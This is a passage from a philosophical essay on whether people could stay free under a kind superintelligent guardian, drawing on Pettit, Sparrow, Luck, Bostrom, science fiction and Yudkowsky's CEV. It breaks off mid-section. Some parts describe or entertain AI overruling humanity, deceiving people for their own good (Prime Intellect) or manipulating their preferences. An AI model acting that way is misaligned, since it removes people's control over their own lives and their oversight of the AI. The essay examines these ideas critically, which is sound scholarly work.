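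Hinton seemed to think it an advantage that people couldn't get rid of an AI mother. 21stcentech's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology "Motherly Instincts"* quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "You can't fire your mother, thankfully." This makes sense as protection against people who would foolishly switch off a kind AI. But people might not be able to leave an AI mother the way grown children can move out.

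Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told Egan that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She wanted AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency", and thought that nobody should give up their dignity or have to. In Darwall's terms, she was asking for respect, whereas Hinton was describing care. She seems right that respect is missing from Hinton's account, but she doesn't answer his worry about how people could keep their agency alongside something that can easily outwit them.

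Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun's systems could only pursue particular goals, within built-in guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans. Mothers, however, aren't usually subservient to their children. If LeCun's design worked, people could order the AI to teach them without waiting until it thought they were ready. Hinton doubts that subservience would survive a large gap in intelligence, so the two proposals differ more than LeCun suggested.

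The philosopher Paul Thagard doubted that a computer could have maternal instincts. According to TechCentral.ie's summary, he argued that these instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, and that a machine could at best simulate caring and might behave differently when its incentives changed. Darwall also thought that caring about someone involves feelings, such as sadness on their behalf, so an AI without feelings might not fully care about anyone. In practice, though, what matters is whether it would reliably act as a caring person would. Biology doesn't guarantee this even in humans, since some mothers neglect their children. Engineers might find a different mechanism that works as well or better, but Thagard's objection is a reason not to assume that they have.

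Hinton said other AI mothers would have to restrain a rogue one. The League of Nations had a similar arrangement, in which Britain and France governed territories under its mandates and also sat on the Council that received reports on those territories. Other AI mothers might well stop a cruel one, but if they all agreed that humans should stay dependent, no one could overrule them.

### Whether people owe animals the same help

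People are more intelligent than other animals, but hardly anyone thinks they have failed a dog by not making it intelligent enough to read. George Dvorsky, a writer on the ethics of enhancement, argued in "All Together Now" (2008) that people will have a duty to enhance other animals once the technology exists. He called this "uplift", a term familiar from David Brin's novels. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. Dvorsky thought that if they also didn't know their species, they would want animals to have the chance of greater intelligence.

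The bioethicist Sarah Chan argued more cautiously in "Should We Enhance Animals?" (2009) that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, enhancing animals can be one too.

Dvorsky's thought experiment relies on choosers who already think like humans, and who may value intelligence for reasons that would mean nothing to a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee wants food, safety, companions and somewhere to roam. She can't want to follow a debate in parliament, and she won't grow into an adult who could. Protecting her forest and leaving her alone arguably promotes the agency that she can have and wants. Chan's argument is harder to resist when an enhancement would serve an interest the animal already has, such as avoiding a painful disease. Even then, it matters whose purposes the change would serve. Farmers have altered cattle for thousands of years for their own purposes, such as getting more milk,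 which doesn't make the cows better off.

Humans can see that there are things they don't understand, ask for help with them, and refuse the help if it looks too risky. So a steward couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that it treats people much as kind people treat chimpanzees. If a chimpanzee used sign language to ask her keeper to make her more intelligent, and clearly understood what she was asking, a keeper who cared about her couldn't respond just by giving her more food.

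## The case for and against living permanently under a kind superior

A keeper could grant the chimpanzee's every request and still hold the only key to her enclosure. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, thinks this kind of power is what matters. His paper "Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master" (2023) takes up Minsky's remark about pets and argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it never harmed them. Sparrow concluded that if anyone could really build such an AI, there is strong reason to stop the research that leads to it. He did not conclude that the AI should help people become its equals.

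### Why kindness leaves people unfree

Sparrow took his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, a leading defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome. The Romans thought that a slave with an easygoing master was still a slave. He might go where he liked all day, but only because his master let him. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit turned this thought into a definition. One agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

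1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

Power is "arbitrary" here if the people it affects have no reliable control over it, so even a wise and well-meant decision can be arbitrary.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove an option, penalize it, deceive someone about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. A superintelligence would presumably be good at all of them, and people might never notice the deception. But Pettit thinks people are unfree when they are insecure in their basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage their own affairs. By that standard, a superintelligence that controlled only trivial matters, such as the color of streetlights, would not dominate anyone.

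Kindness doesn't reduce domination, because domination is defined by what the powerful party can do. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her speak freely at election time, so she speaks by his permission. A tyrant might buy the company next year, but that is only a risk, and she should worry about it in proportion to its likelihood. Her present employer already has power over her, even if he will probably never use it. By the same reasoning, making a steward more reliably kind lowers the risk that it will hurt people without making them any less dominated.

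Sparrow considered several ways around this. The steward might act only in people's interests, but Sparrow replied that a benevolent dictator "is still a dictator". Or it might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow saw some merit in this, but he thought citizens must also be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that outwitted every attempt to limit its power, so even if it held a referendum every week, it would follow the results only by choice.

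Engineers might instead build an AI that could not want to act against people. Sparrow allowed that this could preserve freedom, but he doubted that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a mind restricted in this way would count as an agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous if its designers had slightly misunderstood people's interests.

Sparrow's last argument uses Pettit's eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one of them is rich. Sparrow expected people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats do to their owners. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, describes how a slave adjusts his behavior to suit his master, who therefore controls him without having to interfere.

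Some people would feel no fear, because they were brave or never thought about the AI's power. Pettit's version of the test allows for this, since it depends on whether the other's power to interfere gives people good reason for fear or deference. Intelligence isn't part of the test. A shop assistant can look a Nobel laureate in the eye because the laureate has no power over her. Sparrow wrote that people couldn't have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because they wouldn't be its equals, but this confuses equality of ability with equality of standing. His argument also needs the premise that a large enough advantage in intelligence brings power that nothing can check.

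Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defends something close to this premise. When an institution dominates people, republicans usually prescribe reform, such as tighter oversight or new officials. Legislators can check a central bank, for example, because they understand enough about inflation to tell when the bank is failing, and they can change its mandate. Rost argues that if the domination comes from the gap in capability, this prescription "loses its target", since any human overseer would face the same gap. He concludes that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that a permanent gap calls for new theory.

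*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) points out, in discussing AI that restricts human freedom, that every government limits people's freedom. That doesn't make this argument an objection to all government, because on Pettit's view a government can interfere without dominating. Suppose a town decides to build a prison behind a woman's house. If she shares control of the system equally with her neighbors, and it would have reached the same decision without anyone's ill will or indifference, she can put the result down to tough luck. If a steward chose the site, she would have no share in the decision and could contest it only by appealing to the steward.

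### An argument that would also rule out God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepted for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but asked whether this would be so bad. The answer affects whether anyone should build one. People board planes despite the chance of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they should stay at home however unlikely a crash was. Likewise, if the best that superintelligence can offer people is life as a pet, and that is a bad way to live, there is no need to calculate the odds of extinction before deciding not to build it.

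Luck tested Sparrow's reasoning by applying it to God. By that reasoning, people should want to be free, so they shouldn't want anything to dominate them. God could interfere in their choices and they would have no control over it, so they shouldn't want God to exist.

Luck used the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good, because such a being knows what is best and always does it. Each of Sparrow's points seems to apply to this God too. God's goodness doesn't give people control over God, and being consulted wouldn't let them remove God from power. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. God can't want to do evil, but Luck thought God is still an agent, just as you are still an agent even though you can't want to torture a child for fun. So anyone who hopes that God exists, whether or not they believe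 it, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Some people would accept the conclusion instead. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God, because he didn't want the universe to be like that. The comparison may also be too favorable to AI, because Swinburne's God is good by nature, whereas a company would have to train its AI to be good and might fail. That makes the AI riskier, but Sparrow meant his argument to hold even if the AI was certain to stay friendly. I think Luck's parallel answers that claim for people who would welcome God, but not for people like Nagel.

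Luck then gave a reason to want less than complete freedom. In Luck's example, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent, and decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its luxuries. If the AI can't act against humanity's interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If it can, it stops the attack. Luck thought the second outcome was better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

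On this view, people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while still letting a good AI step in when that would be right. It wouldn't always be right to prevent a wrong. Luck thought it worth stopping a parent who punished a child with a lit cigarette, but not one who scolded a child a little too harshly.

A republican can agree that someone ought to stop the attack on the aliens. Police can stop a murder without being anyone's master, provided the public controls them. In Luck's first future, the AI serves only the would-be murderers. If the aliens had shared control over it, the AI could have stopped the attack without holding unchecked power. So the example shows that humanity shouldn't have sole control of a superintelligence, but not that the AI should be free of everyone's control. Luck could reply that there may be nobody suitable to share control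 with when the time comes.

Luck also drew on parenting to support his argument. Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argued that parents can't avoid dominating their children to some extent. They decide what the family eats and how it spends its Sundays, sometimes to suit themselves, and monitoring all these decisions would destroy the intimacy children need. Luck acknowledged that adults differ from children, but took parenting to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

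Gheaus's argument justifies less freedom for a steward than this suggests. She thinks even justified domination of children is regrettable, so adults should keep it to a minimum. She would take away parents' right to exclude other caring adults from a child's life, so that the child has someone else to turn to when care at home fails. She also thinks children have an interest in getting the means to become autonomous, and in making more of their own decisions as they become able to. A steward that followed her advice would have to share its power and help people outgrow it.

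She also judges parents by a standard that doesn't obviously apply to power over adults. Small children can't control how others use power over them, so she asks whether that power serves their interests. Pettit asks whether adults control the power others have over them. Anyone who applies the children's standard to adults living under a superintelligence assumes from the start that those adults have lost the right to run their own lives.

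Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, rejected Luck's approach as highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. People who didn't understand the AI couldn't tell whether it was protecting their freedom or only claiming to. Understanding it might not help much either, because people could see exactly what it was doing and be unable to stop it, or the few engineers who understood it could end up with the power themselves.

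Luck claimed only that being dominated by a friendly AI needn't be bad if the AI were the right kind of agent, and wasn't confident that it would be. The claim assumes that the AI's goodness could make up for people's loss of control, which Sparrow denies. Anyone using the claim to justify building a superintelligence would also need good evidence that the AI was the right kind of agent, and Koutsakis and Giannakaki's objection is a reminder that such evidence would be hard to get.

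### Living well without power

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, has a different theory of what is wrong with slavery and caste, one that gives less reason to object to a kind superior. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argued that people mainly object to being another person's inferior. According to Pettit, this inferiority requires more than unequal power. The stronger party has to use or welcome the power, or the weaker party has to submit to it, for example by feeling afraid or grateful.

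Pettit compared the two theories using Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife. If Nora's problem is inferiority, Torvald could solve it by feeling only goodwill toward her and regretting his power. But if her problem is domination, only a change in the law can solve it, because Torvald can't give up his legal power by being nice.

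Kolodny also thinks that only a natural person can be another person's superior, so a state can't be, although its officials can. If we extend this to AI, a steward that wasn't a person couldn't make anyone its inferior, and living under it might be more like being subject to the weather. But the owners of an AI company could still be everyone's superiors if they controlled it. Kolodny grants that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable too, but he finds inferiority the more serious complaint.

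Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks whether people could still live well if machines did everything better. People would lose their jobs, but the larger problem, which Bostrom calls deep redundancy, is that much of what they do in their free time would lose its practical point too. A machine could choose their clothes better than they can, a drug could keep them fit, and a robot could look after their children more skillfully.

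He thought life could still be good. People could enjoy themselves, appreciate beauty, do things for their own sake, or adopt goals that they had to reach by their own efforts. A golfer, for example, doesn't want a machine to put the ball in the hole for her. Some purposes also come from relationships and traditions. A man who wants to visit his mother's grave every year can't send a robot instead.

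Yudkowsky rejected invented roles as a substitute for real ones, so golf might not satisfy him. But he can't easily dismiss the visit to the grave, because nobody invented that purpose to keep the man busy. Bostrom's utopians could also be greatly enhanced and still be redundant, as an extra Mind would be in the Culture.

None of this answers Sparrow, because Bostrom mostly set aside politics and AI safety to ask how good life could be if both went well. The golfer might have a wonderful life on a course that the steward could close tomorrow. Someone who thinks that only the quality of the golfer's life matters will see no loss unless the steward closes the course or she worries that it might. Sparrow thinks she has already lost something important. I find this hard to settle by argument, though people seem to care about their rights even when they don't expect to need them.

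### Animals that will always depend on people

People have also argued about whether permanent dependence wrongs real pets. Gary Francione, a legal scholar who has lived with rescued dogs, thinks people should look after existing domestic animals but stop breeding them. A dog depends on its owner to decide when it eats and goes outside, and breeders have made dogs compliant to suit this life. In "The Case Against Pets" (2016), Francione and Anna Charlton wrote that if there were only two dogs left, they wouldn't let them breed, even if every puppy were guaranteed a loving home.

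Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka disagreed with this position in *Zoopolis* (2011). They accepted that people had wronged animals by domesticating them, but not that the animals should therefore die out. A society that has brought people in as slaves can put things right by making them and their descendants full members. Donaldson and Kymlicka proposed that domestic animals should likewise become citizens. The animals would have the right to stay where they live and to get medical care, and public decisions would have to take their interests into account. Animals can show what they want, and people who know them well can help interpret it. Like Kittay and MacIntyre, Donaldson and Kymlicka saw dependence as an ordinary and dignified part of life.

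Francione and Sparrow both want to prevent an unequal relationship by not creating one of the parties, pets in Francione's case and a superintelligent steward in Sparrow's. Once a steward existed, Sparrow's solution would come too late, and Francione's would require people to stop having children. *Zoopolis* would then be more useful, because it describes how dependents could have a recognized place in a society they didn't run.

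But the animals' citizenship depends on people continuing to honor it, and the dogs couldn't do anything if people repealed it. Donaldson and Kymlicka make a good case that permanent dependence needn't be disrespectful, but they don't show that dependents can be free in Pettit's sense. A defender of permanent asymmetry could reply that dogs don't need this kind of freedom. That reply is less convincing when applied to humans, who can understand that someone has power over them and resent it.

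Breeding has made dogs so well suited to living with people that their contentment can't show whether the arrangement was fair to their ancestors. If a steward spent several generations making humans more docile, their contentment would also be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test", which an AI passes only if it recognizes that "domesticating" humans would be wrong and avoids doing it. Manipulating people's preferences would count as domestication.

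### People who would choose to stay as they are

Some people like the idea of being pets. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, as saying in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet" and always have someone looking after them. Wozniak also said he had started feeding his dog steak, on the principle of treating others as he would want to be treated.

Wozniak combined two choices that people could make separately, whether to enhance their minds and whether to have a say in how they are governed. A woman might refuse a brain implant because she likes her mind as it is, and still insist on a vote. Her neighbor might want to be much more intelligent but have no interest in politics. People who refuse enhancement would remain less capable than the superintelligence, but they wouldn't have agreed to be ruled by it.

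Even people who consent to being ruled wouldn't be free in Pettit's sense unless they could change their minds. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up the freedom that was supposed to justify letting him choose. A yearly agreement that people could really end would be different. Gheaus notes that adults make themselves vulnerable to the people they love, and that this is less objectionable because they can leave, though they often lose a lot by leaving. People might have nowhere to go to escape a steward, and their children would be born under it without having agreed to anything.

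Still, forcing enhancement on people who had considered it carefully and refused would clearly be a use of the power that Sparrow fears. Anyone who opposes domination therefore has to let some people remain far below the AI in ability for as long as they like. Those people would also need protection from enhanced humans, who could dominate them even if the AI did not.

### Whether growth would answer Sparrow

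Suppose Torvald pays for Nora to study law, and she becomes a much better lawyer than he is. If the law still puts her in his power, her degree hasn't freed her, although it may help her argue for changing the law. Likewise, people could become as intelligent as the steward, but they would still fail the eyeball test if it still controlled the power plants, the weapons and the computers that some of them ran on.

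With parity in power, people could resist the steward about as well as it could resist them, so they would have no special reason to fear or flatter it. How many people reached parity would matter too. Pettit quotes Cicero's remark that liberty isn't liberty unless it is equal throughout. If only a thousand people caught up with the steward, everyone else might have a thousand more masters.

Until people reach parity, the steward decides whether they ever will. Roman slaves were in a similar position. Masters often freed slaves, and some slaves saved to buy their freedom, but the law treated the savings as the master's property. A slave who hoped to be freed in five years was no freer in the meantime and had an extra reason to please his master. People waiting for enhancement might likewise hesitate to criticize the steward, even if it had never punished anyone for doing so.

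The steward could reduce this problem by giving away control early. It could publish its methods, let people run their own clinics, and give several independent groups the equipment to carry on without its help. While it remained much stronger, it could still take everything back. But domination comes in degrees, as Luck notes Pettit has acknowledged. A steward that would have to fight well-equipped people to regain control has less power over them than one that would only have to change its mind.

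If Sparrow is right that people should never put themselves under a steward's domination, the prospect of uplift wouldn't make it acceptable to build one. Even the best plan for uplift would start with a period of domination, and people couldn't be sure that it would end. If a steward already existed, though, Sparrow's reasons for opposing it would also be reasons to want uplift, provided that people gained power as well as intelligence and the steward couldn't easily take that power back. Uplift would then give people a chance to escape domination that would otherwise be permanent.

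## Kind superior guardians in fiction

Sparrow's friendly master is an abstraction, so it is hard to judge how much people would mind living under such a master. A novelist has to decide what the guardian forbids and what happens to someone who complains. These details can reveal drawbacks that a general description leaves out. Readers can also test their intuitions by comparing two guardians who differ in one respect and checking whether they object to both.

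### Guardians who leave people nothing to do

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." Underhill, who sells a clumsier kind of robot, finds a humanoid at his office with a form that would transfer his property in exchange for its service. It calls his signature a legal formality and tells him he has no real choice. When he says he would rather support his own family, it answers that men no longer need to care for themselves. Later that day he runs a stop light, and another humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for humans.

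Early in the story, Underhill whistles while he mends a sagging screen door. He once wanted to build power plants, and he likes working with his hands. A humanoid would fix the door better, but it wouldn't let him use a hammer.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids and has spent decades trying to stop them. When his last attempt fails, they operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful, believing that a tumor had made him imagine it all. Underhill is horrified, and in a passage quoted in Galaxy Press's *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, he hurriedly assures his own humanoid that he is perfectly happy. "You won't have to operate on me," he says. Since people may have been altered or may be afraid to complain, nobody can learn anything about the humanoids' rule by asking them whether they like it.

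The story is a strong case against overprotection, but a weaker one against a comfortable life under a steward. The humanoids forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews, and few defenders of a permanent gap want that. Williamson traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults were always trying to protect him. In a comment on the Galaxy Press article, one reader recalled telling Williamson that the story was about tyranny with good intentions. According to the reader, Williamson seemed shocked and said it was about misused technology. Better instructions might have fixed the humanoids if Williamson was right, but would only have made them more pleasant masters if the problem was tyranny.

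In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, the guardian is a computer called Prime Intellect that follows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. These laws require a robot to protect humans from harm, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Prime Intellect makes everyone immortal and gives them almost anything they ask for. Caroline, the heroine, finds this life meaningless and forgets her emptiness only during violent stunts.

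In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams explained that his characters are angry because they can no longer grow in any direction that interests them. Lawrence, who built the computer, can't repair it. Another character can't kill anybody, which suggests that a guardian shouldn't let people grow in every direction they want.

That sounds like an argument for uplift, but Williams found the idea that greater intelligence would fulfill people "entirely unconvincing". He had known casino card counters who were so good at blackjack that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. They had enjoyed getting better, but they could no longer improve. Williams himself pointed out that blackjack is a small game, and someone who mastered it could take up mathematics. He replied that an immortal who keeps growing must eventually run out of room, so people would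 sometimes have to "un-grow", perhaps by gradually forgetting things. Even if he was right, people might not reach that limit for a very long time, so it would be a strange reason not to start growing.

At the end of the novel, Lawrence and Caroline find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal again, and discover that another day of life is worth working for. Williams later suggested that Prime Intellect might have staged this because it had learned that what people ask for isn't always what they need. In that case, Prime Intellect would have deceived Caroline to give her back a life that required effort, and Williams thought she would be furious when she found out.

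### Why the Culture's citizens rarely become Minds

Most citizens of Iain M. Banks's Culture are happy without having been surgically altered to be so. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) describes a society in which nothing is compulsory and people work only as a hobby. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. On starships, however, humans have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". If they suggest a detour to watch a supernova, the Minds that run the ships at least pretend to listen.

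In *Look to Windward* (2000), a man wants to run cable cars across a wilderness. The Mind in charge of the habitat dislikes the idea and won't build them, but it lends him the manufacturing capacity to build them himself. Opponents start taking his work apart. After several rounds of voting, including votes on who may vote, he is allowed to finish, provided he never builds cable cars anywhere else. People in the Culture can also refuse to go along with much larger decisions. Banks wrote that its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight the Idirans, a rival civilization, and that the minority who opposed the war broke away with millions of ships. Pets can't break away like this, but a human who joined that group would probably still have lived aboard a ship that a Mind controlled.

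Banks took the problem of uselessness seriously. He thought people would find mere enjoyment slightly empty, so he gave them the good works that Yudkowsky rejected as invented roles. In a 2010 interview with Jude Roberts (2014), he said that the Culture's artists create for their own fulfillment and not to prove how brilliant they are, because they know that "almost any Mind could do it better".

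A composer in *Look to Windward* asks a Mind what the point of writing a symphony is if the Mind could write one just as good in his style. The Mind reminds him of climbers who struggle up a mountain for days and find people at the top who flew there for a picnic, as the climbers could have done. This is a good defense of climbing, but it would comfort a composer less if he wanted to write something the world would otherwise lack.

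Citizens of the Culture can become Minds, but not many do. Banks mentioned people who have their personalities copied into AIs before they die, but he thought of such changes partly as fashions. Over nine thousand years, the Culture has been through eras when people linked themselves closely to machines or redesigned their bodies. By the time of the novels it has returned, "probably temporarily", to a more classical human form.

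Banks gave another reason in *In conversation with David Conyers* (Conyers, 2011). He said that machines built from scratch would always be better at being machines than converted humans, so people would try everything and then mostly go back to being recognizably human. This is a good reason not to become a Mind in order to compete with Minds. It is less persuasive for someone who just wants to understand more than she does now, which is closer to the growth Yudkowsky found missing from the Culture.

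Advanced civilizations in the novels can "Sublime", or leave the material universe for a higher form of existence. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* suggested this as an explanation, because if the people who most want to be more than human keep leaving, those who stay will be content as they are. Banks told Roberts that the Culture as a whole has put off Subliming because it would be selfish to go while there is still good to do.

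The Culture makes a permanent gap between humans and Minds look acceptable without banning growth. The Minds do quite well at offering growth and letting people refuse it, though a critic could ask how much they influenced the fashion for staying human, since people have lived alongside them for thousands of years. Unlike present-day people, the citizens are born with thousands of genetic alterations, and Banks told Conyers that he would be slightly below average in intelligence among them. He doubted that our species could achieve anything like the Culture without changing its genes, perhaps by removing any that cause xenophobia. So even if his citizens' contentment is believable, it doesn't tell us much about how present-day humans would feel in their place.

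### Guardians who raise others

In David Brin's Uplift novels, which began with *Sundiver* (1980), almost every intelligent species owes its intelligence to an older one. The older species, called the patron, alters its client's genes over many generations until the client can take part in galactic civilization. In return, the client owes its patron a hundred thousand years of service, after which it can become a patron itself. Some patrons treat their clients well and others use them as soldiers, but both have an obvious motive for uplifting them.

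Clients have some advantages over the peoples whom the League of Nations placed under mandates. The clients' service has a fixed term, and both the patron and galactic institutes examine their progress. But the term is a hundred thousand years, or about four thousand human generations, so a client born near the start would serve for the benefit of very distant descendants.

Humans in Brin's universe are gentler patrons. They have uplifted dolphins and chimpanzees, and in *Startide Rising* (1983) a dolphin captains a starship with humans among its crew. He has real authority even though his species is still being improved. In *The Uplift War* (1987), however, the uplift program still uses colored cards to control which chimpanzees may have children, so a chimpanzee can hold a responsible job but lack permission to become a father. The program is making his species more intelligent partly by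 exercising the kind of power that Pettit's free citizen wouldn't be subject to.

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), the guardians are aliens called the Overlords, who don't disclose their purpose. They end war and poverty, and forbid humans to travel to the stars. People enjoy a golden age that produces little great art, and some start an island colony to keep creativity alive. Then human children begin to develop strange mental powers. They stop responding to their parents and eventually join the Overmind, a vast collective intelligence. No more children are born, and the adults die out.

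The Overlords had been sent to keep humanity safe until this happened. They can never join the Overmind themselves, so in a sense humanity outgrows its guardians, which is more than most advocates of uplift hope for. Yet a mother on the island has lost her son. He didn't choose to leave, nobody asked her, and she can't tell whether anything she loved about him still exists. Clarke's adults don't grow at all, and it is far from clear that their children benefit in any way the children would have recognized. A steward could therefore greatly advance "humanity" without helping any particular human, even though the usual argument for growth is that it would be good for the people who grow.

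### The people who stay behind

Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science" is written as a journal editorial from a future in which some people have become far more intelligent than the rest. Chiang (2000) first published it in *Nature* as "Catching crumbs from the table". These metahumans share their findings directly from brain to brain, by digital neural transfer. Ordinary scientists have submitted no original research for 25 years. They interpret rough translations of metahuman papers, take apart metahuman devices to see how they work, and puzzle over neutrinos from a giant collider under the Gobi Desert.

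Nobody is oppressing humans, the economy is abundant, and they are in no danger of extinction. But the therapy that creates a metahuman has to happen before an embryo's brain begins to form, so adults can't have it. Parents who choose it for a child must either let the child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child out of it, which is severe deprivation for a metahuman. As a result, almost no parents choose the therapy anymore.

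The editorial's best argument for continuing human research is that it might lead to a treatment that lets adults upgrade gradually. Such a treatment would close the greatest cultural divide in history, yet it "might not even occur to metahumans to explore it". Chiang's metahumans fail to help people grow because they are thinking about other things, though the scientists could ask them for help. A superior can be harmless in this way and still not care very much. A steward would be less likely to neglect people for this reason, since it could hardly overlook what so many of them wanted.

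In Stanislaw Lem's *Golem XIV*, which appeared in parts in 1973 and 1981, the American military builds a superintelligent computer called Golem as a strategist, but it finds strategy uninteresting and ends up lecturing to scientists at MIT. It doesn't want to rule humans or look after them. It tells the scientists that humans will one day have to choose between staying human and remaking themselves into something more intelligent, but it doesn't offer to help, and it eventually falls silent.

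Golem believes there are levels of intelligence above its own, and that a mind trying to reach them might not survive the attempt. If so, a human who caught up with Golem would still find greater minds out of reach. People who want parity because they can't bear to be anyone's inferior would have to keep advancing forever, but people who want it to control their own future only need to match whoever has power over them.

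### The limits of an invented mind

Lem had to write lectures for a mind cleverer than his own, and he made them believable by having Golem simplify its thoughts for its audience. Chiang did not show his metahumans directly. Banks let his Minds talk, and one commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* objected that he couldn't really write superintelligences, "having only a human brain to run them on".

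When a fictional guardian fails, it is worth asking whether a more intelligent one would have done better. More intelligence wouldn't improve the humanoids, because their goals are at fault and they would use it to supervise people more thoroughly. Prime Intellect is harder to judge, because a real superintelligence might have noticed Caroline's misery much sooner and found a solution that never occurred to Williams.

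Plots also need something to go wrong. Banks told Conyers that the Culture is mostly trillions of people and machines "having a brilliant, guilt-free time", which would be boring to read about, so he set his stories at its edges. We would learn more about what editors buy than about AI by counting how many kind guardians in fiction turn sinister. The Minds often use humans as pawns, but an imaginary critic in *Amputation of Destiny* similarly dismisses this as "mere fictional evidence".

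A story can still count against a universal claim if the story makes sense and readers agree about what happens in it. Brin's harsher patrons, for example, count against the idea that helping someone grow is enough to prove care. No number of novels could show how often a real superintelligence would behave like those patrons.

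## Whether an AI aimed at our idealized wishes must help us grow

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought that careless programmers were unlikely to trap anyone in a world like Underhill's or Caroline's, because their AI would probably kill everyone first. But programmers skilled enough to give an AI any goal would still have to choose one, and he didn't want them to impose their own opinions. He proposed that the AI should do what humanity would agree it wanted if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. If people's wiser selves would want to grow, an AI with this goal would presumably help them, but it is less clear that CEV requires an AI to help people grow.

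### Fred's diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

A friend who knows where the diamond is could hand Fred box B, advise him to ask for it, or let him look inside both boxes. She could also secretly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Most of these get him the diamond today, but only the last is meant to make him better at choosing.

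Yudkowsky then considered a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the AI must work out how he would want a superintelligence to behave. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have rejected much of what his people believe. The AI has to predict what that better-educated Fred would say.

"Knew more" covers the diamond. "Thought faster" covers a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a much simpler way if he thought for another week. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people disown. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified, so killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. "Had grown up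 farther together" means the AI should predict how people would develop together rather than alone.

Under the rest of the definition, the AI acts where its predictions converge, and leaves options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet. It also acts where people's wishes support one another, and it considers how firmly they hold them. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 percent. People's own views determine which of their desires should count. Their extrapolated wishes could also lead the AI to rewrite or replace the procedure.

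### Why "no" should carry further than "yes"

Yudkowsky named some ways in which a prediction of someone's wishes could be a poor guide. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

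Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require much more agreement and predictability before bringing about an outcome than before preventing one. Preventing one outcome leaves most others open, whereas steering humanity toward a particular outcome rules out nearly all the others. His example was an 80 percent chance that people's far wiser future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this might not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

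An AI that followed this rule would be quick to stop anyone from breeding curiosity out of the human race, but slow to start enhancing people's brains. Feinberg's idea of holding a child's future in trust supports roughly the same approach. But Yudkowsky soon worried that the rule would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to change, so he moved it to a list of features that people might choose for their world later.

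### When the AI would stop overruling people

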